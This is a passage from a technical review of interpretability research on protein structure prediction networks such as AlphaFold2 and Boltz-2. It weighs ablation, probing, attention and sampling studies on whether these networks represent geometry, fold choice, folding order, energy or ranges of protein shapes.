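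Column attention succeeded without row or triangle attention, and Hayes and Krishnan infer from this that the network depends heavily on evolutionary relationships. That seems right, since column attention exchanges information between related sequences. However, the outer product mean, the transitions and the multiplicative updates were still running in this test, so column attention did not produce the result alone.

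The contributions also depend on the protein. Bypassing the pair transition or column attention harmed predictions more for longer proteins (rank correlations between length and loss of 0.56 and 0.40, respectively). Triangle attention mattered slightly more for shorter proteins (−0.19). A claim about what triangle attention does may therefore hold for some proteins and not others.

### Where in the trunk each part matters

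Bypassing a module in all 48 blocks cannot show whether it does the same thing at every depth. Khire and colleagues bypassed modules in progressively more blocks of OpenFold, using the same 552 proteins as for their probes. In the forward series, they bypassed a module in block 0, then in blocks 0 and 1, and so on until they had bypassed it in every block. In the reverse series, they started with block 47 and worked back towards the input. After each step, they ran the whole network and compared the predicted structures with the experimental ones.

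They report three main effects:

- In the forward series, the TM-score fell by about 0.7 as the bypass of the pair transition extended from block 10 to block 20.
- Bypassing all the triangle operations together caused a sudden drop once the forward series reached about block 30.
- In the reverse series, the score dropped sharply once the bypass of the MSA transition reached the middle blocks.

Each point on these curves reflects every block bypassed so far, so a drop at block 30 does not mean that block 30 has a special role. If a protein folds correctly as long as the triangle operations run in at least one of blocks 25 to 35, the forward series fails only at block 35 and the reverse series only at block 25. If the operations must run in all of those blocks, the forward series fails at block 25 and the reverse series at block 35. A forward drop at a later block than the reverse drop therefore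 indicates redundancy, while the opposite order indicates a series of steps that are all necessary.

The sudden drop for the triangle operations implies that the network can do without them in most of the first 30 blocks if they run afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that their function is to keep distances consistent throughout the trunk. Khire and colleagues found that violations of the triangle inequality in the intact network were already falling between about blocks 10 and 20. Either other modules caused that improvement, or the triangle operations did and later blocks can make up for its absence.

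Khire and colleagues combine their results in a hypothesis they call "match and correct". In the match phase, steps on the MSA array bring in evolutionary evidence, which improves the estimates of some distances but makes them less consistent with the rest. In the correct phase, steps on the pair array reconcile the distances. They think this cycle happens twice, with the pair transition important for the first correction and the triangle operations for the second. The middle blocks, where the MSA transition matters and the distances become no easier to decode, would be the second match phase.

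The hypothesis fits the timing of the drops and offers an explanation for the plateau. Timing is most of the evidence for it, though, and Khire and colleagues present it as a proposal to test. The ablations measured the accuracy of the final structure, not the consistency of the decoded distances, so they don't show that bypassing the triangle operations prevents the violations from falling. The null models also showed a rise and fall similar to the one in the real model, so it is unclear whether there are two phases of correction to explain.

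The first correction is also hard to attribute to the pair transition alone. The transition changes the entry for residues 20 and 60 without access to any other entry, so it cannot check that distance against those from 20 to 40 and from 40 to 60. It could act on information that the triangle operations had already brought into the entry, but then both operations would contribute to the correction. A direct test would bypass the triangle operations only in blocks 10 to 20, or only in blocks 30 to 40, and apply the distance probes to the blocks that follow. If the hypothesis is right, the violations should stay high after the second bypass even where the individual distances remain fairly accurate.

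The MSA transition result also bears on the two stages Lu and colleagues describe, in which sequence information enters the pair array early and spatial information accumulates late. If the MSA transition is still essential in the middle of the trunk, some evolutionary information may not yet have reached the pair array. It is also possible that damaging the MSA array does the most harm in the middle blocks.

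### Within one chain and between two

Networks such as Boltz-1 predict complexes of several molecules, so researchers can also study the pair array's entries within chains and between chains separately. For a protein of 100 residues bound to one of 50, 12,500 of the 22,500 entries relate two residues in the same chain and 10,000 relate residues in different chains. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, applies ablation, probes and activation patching to each of these parts in Boltz-1.

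It reports that the within-chain entries encode the geometry of each chain, the between-chain entries control how the molecules are arranged relative to one another, and the single array carries atomic detail within each residue. Linear probes recovered within-chain distances largely from information the MSA module had supplied before the Pairformer began. Between-chain distances became decodable gradually across the Pairformer's layers in every recycling pass.

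In Boltz-1's Pairformer, the sequence array never updates the pair array, and the pair transition treats each entry separately. Within one pass, therefore, only the triangle operations can bring information from one entry into another. If the between-chain distances build up during a pass, the triangle operations must be passing geometry into those entries from within-chain entries or from other between-chain entries. This argument is more specific about function than most ablation results because it relies on the architecture as well as on the probes. It would be stronger if bypassing the triangle operations stopped the between-chain distances from appearing.

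*Dissecting the Black Box of AlphaFold in Protein–Protein Complex Assembly* finds a similar order in AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold3. It tracks how distance constraints spread through the networks during inference and finds that those within each protein settle before those between proteins. This fits its finding that the networks rely little on correlated mutations between proteins. It attributes their poorer results on antibodies to unusual and flexible interfaces, which one would expect if the networks match patterns common elsewhere.

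If correlated mutations between proteins matter little, then pairing the two proteins' sequences by species in the alignment, which makes those correlations visible, should also matter little. *Benchmarking MSA pairing for protein-protein complex structure prediction reveals a depth-over-pairing principle* tested this on 439 complexes of two different proteins and found that paired alignments brought only marginal gains. Gong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after replacing the alignments in their small network with the language model ESM-2. The network's lDDT fell from 0.490 to 0.408 at interfaces between proteins, but only from 0.818 to 0.792 within proteins. They attribute the larger drop at interfaces to the loss of paired alignments, but the replacement removed unpaired alignments too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

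The networks seem to use little covariation between chains. They probably use more within a chain, though AlphaFold3 seems to need little even there. The outer product mean, which brings covariation into the pair array, may therefore have different roles in different parts of the array.

### Attention and the choice between folds

The December 2025 preprint *Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions* assigns attention in AlphaFold the function of selecting between a protein's possible shapes, using simple, sparse patterns of amino acids. Its algorithm, *CAAT*, analyses AlphaFold2's attention heads to find the positions that matter most to a prediction. Changing the amino acids at these positions altered the predictions substantially, and laboratory experiments agreed in several cases. Changing amino acids at other positions had less effect on the predictions, whether or not they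 matter in the real protein.

This is better evidence than attention maps alone, because the researchers altered the input and observed the predicted effect. However, it concerns which residues influence the choice, not how the network gets from those residues to a fold. For XCL1, some heads showed interactions found only in the protein's paired form, which AlphaFold predicted too often. One public reviewer of the preprint suggested comparing both forms with the training set, since AlphaFold may favour the paired form simply because it was trained on more structures like it. If so, attention could still make the selection, but by recalling a common shape rather than weighing evidence about this protein.

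In a conference abstract, *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box*, Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026) report that AlphaFold's choice between the two folds of a fold-switching protein can sometimes be reduced to a linear classifier, which adds up a score for the input and picks a fold based on the total. They used the classifier to find mutations that can be enough to switch a protein's fold, and others that make AlphaFold predict the wrong structure.

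A linear rule can reproduce the network's selection of a fold without being the mechanism behind it. The trunk could compute many distances and compare them to select a fold, and the result could still follow a simple rule over a narrow range of mutations. But if changing a few amino acids switches the whole structure from helices to strands, then for these proteins part of the Evoformer's function looks more like selecting a fold than assembling one from separate distances.

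### Whether the Evoformer builds the geometry and the structure module draws it

Ablations of the standard AlphaFold2 support the first half of this slogan. Hayes and Krishnan found that setting the pair array to zero before the structure module ruined the predictions, as did replacing it with random noise of the same mean and spread. The structure module cannot work out a fold without the information the trunk stores in the pair array. The same changes to the MSA array had little effect on most proteins.

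*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* appears to contradict this, because it says that the structure ultimately resides in the single array, which comes from the first row of the MSA array. It bases this on the retrained variant without invariant point attention, in which training had to put the whole fold into the single array. In the standard network, the structure module can read the pair array directly, so training puts less pressure on the trunk to store the whole fold in the single array too. The variant therefore does not show where the standard network keeps its geometry.

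The standard structure module probably does more than "draw", since it has to produce one shape even if the distances in the pair array conflict, and it may help determine which mirror image is produced.

"Builds" also describes some blocks better than others. The late blocks only adjusted LmrP, whose domains had folded early, but they were still searching for the fold of ORF8. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* suggests that this difference comes from training. The Evoformer sometimes received a nearly complete structure, from a template or an earlier recycling pass, and sometimes almost no structural information, so each block had to learn to improve whatever it was given. A block's function may therefore be to refine the current state, which means building a structure when the state is poor and making small adjustments when it is good.

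The slogan fits networks with a diffusion module less well. *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* swapped activations between Boltz-1's predictions for proteins with and without a bound small molecule. The trunk had not fully determined how binding changes the backbone, and the diffusion module had to reconcile within-chain and between-chain constraints that partly conflicted. *Boltz-Perturb* reports that Boltz-2 often misplaces small molecules even though experiments with the true coordinates show that the network has learned the correct positions. The paper attributes these errors to sampling, which the diffusion module performs.

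Gong and colleagues cut the diffusion module's steps from 200 to 2 without retraining, and the lDDT at interfaces between proteins and small molecules went from 0.65 to 0.645. The default procedure broke down below 10 steps, so they had to stop adding fresh noise at each step and reduce the step size. These results do not show that the diffusion module does little, because two passes through a large network can still involve a great deal of computation. The shortened procedure also occasionally produced overlapping atoms.

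Later designs raise the question of whether the Evoformer's function was ever specific to it. AlphaFold3 largely replaced it with the Pairformer. SimpleFold, which Wang and colleagues built without a pair array, is a little less accurate than AlphaFold2 but much faster, according to Blopig's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*. *Protein Folding with Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) replaces the Evoformer's 48 separate blocks with a single process that uses a simplified block and runs over a continuous depth. If such a network matched AlphaFold2, it would show that the task does not require early and late blocks to have different functions.

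None of these designs can show that a module of AlphaFold2 lacks the function researchers attribute to it. SimpleFold starts from the vectors of a language model that has already learned a good deal about contacts, so that model may do some of the work the Evoformer does in AlphaFold2. On Cummins's account, a part has its function within a particular system, so the triangle operations can have the function of passing geometry between chains in Boltz-1 even if another network arranges its chains without them.

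## Whether the states carry energy and motion as well as shape

Some researchers suggest that AlphaFold2 has learned not just a protein's shape but also the energies of alternative shapes, the order in which the protein folds, or the range of shapes it takes as it moves. A network could represent the distances between a protein's residues without representing any of these. For example, two related proteins can have almost identical distance matrices even though one unfolds at 50 °C and the other stays folded at 90 °C.

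### What each claim would require

A protein in solution keeps changing shape, and the free energy of each shape determines how much time the protein spends in it. For two shapes A and B, the ratio of those times is

p_A / p_B = exp( −(F_A − F_B) / RT )

where F is the free energy and RT, the gas constant times the temperature, is about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. A shape 1.4 kcal/mol below another is therefore about ten times as common. If a network represents energy, some internal quantity should rank shapes by free energy, change when a mutation makes a shape less stable, and influence which shape the network outputs.

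To claim that a network represents folding order, researchers must show that intermediate stages of its computation resemble the partly folded shapes detected in experiments, and that they do so better than a trivial rule. To claim that it represents a protein's range of shapes, they must show that it produces the shapes the protein takes in roughly the right proportions.

A distogram doesn't settle whether a network represents the range of shapes a protein takes. Suppose it gives a 70% probability that two residues are about 6 Å apart and a 30% probability that they are about 14 Å apart. The protein might spend 30% of its time in a more open shape, or it might have one shape that the network predicts with uncertainty. Training compares each distogram with one structure at a time, so at best its probabilities reflect how often each shape occurs in the training set.

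### Confidence as a measure of energy

In 2022 Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold2 has learned an energy function and needs the alignment only to find roughly the right region of shapes. The later stages of the network would then move downhill in energy to the final structure.

To test this, they ran AlphaFold2 without an alignment and supplied a candidate structure as a template. They hid the template's amino acids and removed its side chains beyond Cβ, so the network received a sequence and a bare backbone. They then scored each candidate by multiplying three numbers: the pLDDT, the network's estimate of its own TM-score, and the actual TM-score between the candidate and the output.

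On 133 proteins with thousands of candidate structures each, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' accuracy. The correlation was 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network designed to estimate accuracy, and 0.760 for the energy function of the modelling program Rosetta. Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold2 could not find these structures itself, and its predictions had an average TM-score of only 0.408.

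AlphaFold2 can evidently judge how well a sequence fits a shape without covariation. This is a weaker ability than computing energies, because the test measured how well the network identified the candidate closest to the solved structure, not how much less stable the others were. A network that had learned these proteins' structures in training could also rank the candidates well.

One of their control results also counts against the idea that the states carry energy. When the template kept amino acids that closely matched the target sequence, AlphaFold2 became overconfident in the candidate, but the energy of a sequence in a given shape does not depend on which amino acids the template lists. The preprint described the learned energy function as "highly-accurate", while the abstract of the journal version calls it "approximate".

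### Energies implied by the predicted atoms

Predicted structures offer another test, because atoms in real proteins adopt low-energy arrangements more often than high-energy ones. *An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold* (Lyu, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 3.4 million interactions in 3,939 structures. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 captured basic energetic principles, but both showed pervasive biases in the arrangements they predicted, for both bonded and non-bonded atoms. Nearly a third of the side chains' interaction partners were wrong. Repeated sampling from AlphaFold3 also did not reproduce the ranges of shapes derived from experiments.

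A network can thus place the backbone accurately while getting many of the contacts that stabilise it wrong. This is more consistent with representing distances between residues than with representing energy, because energy depends on the atomic details of those contacts.

Lu and colleagues found that the trunks of three networks respond to electric charge when forming hairpins. *Assessing the validity of leucine zipper constructs predicted by AlphaFold* (2025) reports that AlphaFold accurately identified the regions that form leucine zippers, in which two helices coil around each other, but still predicted that the helices would pair when clashing charges made this improbable. A charge direction in a network's internal states that affects the fold in one setting is therefore not evidence that the network weighs electrostatic energy in general.

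An energy function should also be sensitive to mutations. Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold often keeps the original fold when mutations should destabilise it, and *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold* (2026) reports the same. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI, 2026) announced that its researchers had found that leading predictors routinely produce physically and chemically impossible structures.

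These studies all evaluate the output. An impossible structure could come from the module that places the atoms, so the trunk might still hold information about energy that later steps do not use.

### The order in which proteins fold

The structures that Jumper and colleagues built from successive Evoformer blocks look like a film of a protein folding. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested whether such intermediate structures match experiments, using 170 proteins whose folding had been timed in the laboratory. DeepMind supplied the AlphaFold2 structures, and Outeiral and colleagues modified seven other programs to save their intermediate structures.

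Of the 170 proteins, 90 fold in a single step and 80 pass through at least one intermediate. To classify a predicted pathway, Outeiral and colleagues found when the contacts between each pair of helices or strands formed fastest. They took one burst of contacts to mean a single step and several bursts to mean intermediates. AlphaFold2 classified the proteins with an accuracy of 0.613, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the chain length reached 0.656.

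For proteins that fold in one step, the timing of the burst in AlphaFold2's pathway correlated only weakly with the measured folding rate (−0.23). Later bursts went with slower folding, as expected, but Outeiral and colleagues could not claim significance with one pathway per protein. They also compared the predicted intermediates with hydrogen–deuterium exchange data, which show which parts of a partly folded chain water can still reach. For seven of nine proteins, the overlap between AlphaFold2's contacts and the measured ones was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

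The film may not show how a protein folds, because each frame is an estimate of the finished fold at that block, not of a partly folded chain. A full alignment can also reveal a contact between residues far apart in the sequence before the network has settled any local structure, which has no counterpart in a chain folding in water.

Chang and Perez removed this complication in 2026 by running AlphaFold2 without an alignment or templates. According to Mehta's *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, which cites their work, the network then assembled proteins over successive iterations. The intermediates and the order of events agreed with earlier simulations and with ψ-value analysis, an experimental method that shows which parts of a protein are already in contact at the point of highest free energy during folding.

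This is better evidence for folding order than the block-by-block structures, but it needs comparing with a simple baseline, comparable to chain length in the work of Outeiral and colleagues. Residues close together in the chain tend to meet early in real folding, but a network without an alignment might also place them first merely because nearby residues are easier to predict. If a rule based on separation along the chain gave the same order, the agreement would be weak evidence about folding.

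Few proteins allow a detailed comparison. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025) notes the lack of experimentally determined structures of folding intermediates. *PathDiffusion* (2026) says that how proteins fold is still unresolved, and it introduces a separate generative model to simulate folding pathways.

### Weakening the Evoformer's weights

Mehta's own experiments ask whether AlphaFold2's weights contain information about a protein's range of shapes that its normal predictions leave out. In each of the first d Evoformer blocks, Mehta replaced every weight tensor W with

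W′ = λ · G_σ(W)

where G_σ replaces each weight with a local average of its neighbours in the tensor and λ shrinks the result. The main settings were λ = 0.75 and σ = 0.30. Each run used 32 recycling passes and so produced 33 structures.

For ubiquitin, a protein of 76 residues, the average error stayed between 0.65 and 0.85 Å when up to 20 blocks were weakened, compared with 0.72 Å for the unaltered network. There were exceptions, such as a complete collapse of the structure at exactly three blocks. The error rose to 3.89 Å with 30 weakened blocks and 23 Å with 34, then fell to between 3 and 5 Å with nearly all 48 weakened.

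Mehta followed three groups of contacts. In all 84 settings strong enough to break them but gentle enough to show an order, the group around one helix and the end of the chain's fourth strand broke first. The folding nucleus, a hairpin packed against a helix, lasted at least as long as any other group. This order matches the one in which the contacts break when chemicals unfold the protein. Mehta points out that it does not match the order in which they form during folding, so the result concerns the protein's stability rather than its folding pathway.

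The residues that varied most between recycling passes were also those that move most in a simulation of ubiquitin. With 4 to 24 weakened blocks, the correlation was mostly between 0.83 and 0.89, and it remained between 0.66 and 0.79 after allowing for how deeply each residue is buried. However, the variation was about 18 times smaller than in the simulation. The sizes were closest with 31 weakened blocks, but the structures were then partly unfolded.

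To check that general damage did not cause the pattern, Mehta added two kinds of noise, each of which changed every tensor by the same total amount as the deliberate change. White noise has no structure, while spectral noise keeps the frequencies of the deliberate change but scrambles how they line up with the weights. Results with both kinds depended heavily on the random draw. White noise broke the protein chain in 80% of runs, typically in 25 places. The deliberate change broke it in 18% of runs, nearly always by stretching a single bond.

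The controls are less informative than they seem, because shrinking the weights accounts for over 99% of the deliberate change. Multiplying weights by 0.75 makes each block do less of what it normally does, while noise makes it do something new, so shrinking should damage the protein more smoothly. The experiment then resembles a partial version of Khire and colleagues' experiment, which bypassed modules from the first block onwards, and the contacts that survive longest may be those for which the network has the strongest evidence. That evidence could correlate with stability because evolution tends to conserve the contacts that hold a fold together. A useful control would weaken the evidence in another way, for instance by removing sequences from the alignment, and check whether the contacts broke in the same order.

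Mehta does not rule out a smooth failure of the network as an explanation. Mehta reduced the alignment from the usual 512 sequence clusters and 5,120 extra sequences to 64 of each, because larger alignments suppressed the response. Ubiquitin and its relatives are also common in the training data, so AlphaFold2 may have learned which parts of ubiquitin vary between solved structures.

KaiB, the circadian clock protein with two folds, gave a different result. AlphaFold2 normally predicts one fold, and shrinking the weights of its blocks only unfolded the structure. Across 71,775 structures, similarity to both folds fell together, and none of the 31 structures that narrowly passed a TM-score of 0.5 to the other fold really resembled it. The result was the same for all five of AlphaFold2's trained models. The weights may still contain the other fold, and shrinking them may just be a poor way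 to find it, since AF-cluster had obtained both of KaiB's folds from AlphaFold2 by changing the alignment.

The five models disagreed about α-synuclein, a disordered protein of 140 residues linked to Parkinson's disease. Before any change to the weights, one model predicted an extended chain that was 45% helix, while another predicted a compact chain with no helix. The spread in overall size between models was 14.6% of the average, compared with 2.3% for ubiquitin. Their pooled structures covered the core of the range seen in simulations. But no single network contained that pooled range, so the overlap is poor evidence that any of them represents how α-synuclein moves. Three proteins are also too few to tell when the method works.

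### Sampling rare shapes from Boltz-2

The diffusion module in networks such as Boltz-2 gives a more direct measure of a network's range of shapes. Repeated runs on one protein give different structures, and researchers can compare how often each shape appears with how often the real protein takes it. A shape with a probability of one in 100,000 would take about 100,000 runs to appear once.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, reached such shapes with transition path sampling, a method from molecular simulation. It takes a complete run of the diffusion module, keeps the early part, and repeats the rest with slightly different noise:

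ξ′ = ρξ + √(1 − ρ²) z

Here ξ is the old noise at a step, z is fresh noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the new run is to the old one. The method accepts the new structure with probability min(1, exp(V(s) − V(s′))), where s and s′ summarise the old and new shapes and V is a penalty that is larger for shapes visited often. The penalty pushes the search towards rare shapes, and a later correction removes its effect to recover Boltz-2's own probabilities.

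The shapes were often plausible, but their proportions were usually wrong. Chignolin, a designed hairpin of ten residues, is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments. In Boltz-2, the chance of leaving the folded shape was 0.0025%. By the formula above, that makes the folded hairpin about 6 kcal/mol too stable. For Src, an enzyme that switches between an inactive and an active form, Hasyim found only the inactive one. But the residues that varied most between Boltz-2's structures were largely those that move in the real switch, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Boltz-2 may therefore carry some information about where the protein moves, but little about how far or how often it does.

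The best evidence that Boltz-2 does more than recall training structures comes from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that carries amino acids to the ribosome. For EF-Tu without its usual small-molecule partner, Boltz-2 predicted a compact form, an open form, and a half-open form that resembles no structure in the training set. One physics-based energy model had a minimum at the half-open form, but another did not. The predicted proportions of the forms were again doubtful. Crystals of EF-Tu bound to GDP show the open form, but Boltz-2 gave that form a probability of 0.0009%. The physics-based model did not penalise the open form, which suggests that the error lies in Boltz-2.

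Hasyim concludes that Boltz-2 learns physically plausible shapes but generates them in the wrong proportions. This partly supports the claim that the model captures the range of shapes, but the claim that it captures energy nearly fails, because the proportions depend on the shapes' relative energies.

### Which activations would carry the content

Weakening a network's weights or sampling its outputs tests the network as a whole. If AlphaFold2's predicted contacts break in order of stability, that order could depend on the alignment, the pair array, the structure module or all of them. No particular activation has been shown to represent stability.

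Mehta recorded ubiquitin's pair array at every block, but measured only the overall magnitude of each pair's 128 numbers. After the average across settings was subtracted, a single axis accounted for 97% of the remaining variation between the deliberate changes, and the settings fell along it in order of strength. But shrinking the weights that write to the array should change its magnitude in proportion, whether or not the array holds anything about energy or motion.

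For side chains, *AF2χ* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the activations, since it estimates how much each side chain rotates partly from predictions that AlphaFold2 makes in its inner layers. According to a public review on PREreview, the method also mixes in angle distributions from many crystal structures. Some of the estimated variation in angles therefore comes from outside the network, and only a comparison without those distributions would show how much the inner layers contribute. Chauhan's linear probes on the pair array test backbone motion more cleanly, but they did hardly better than probes on a language model.

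In Boltz-2, researchers could separate the trunk's contribution from the diffusion module's. Transition path sampling varies only the noise and keeps the diffusion module's other inputs, including the trunk's arrays, fixed. Researchers could therefore patch the pair array from a run of EF-Tu with GDP into a run without GDP and measure how the probability of the open form changes. If the probability changed with the array, and a direction in the array predicted such changes for other proteins, that direction would be a candidate for representing relative energy. Researchers would still need measured proportions of each form to show that the energies were right.
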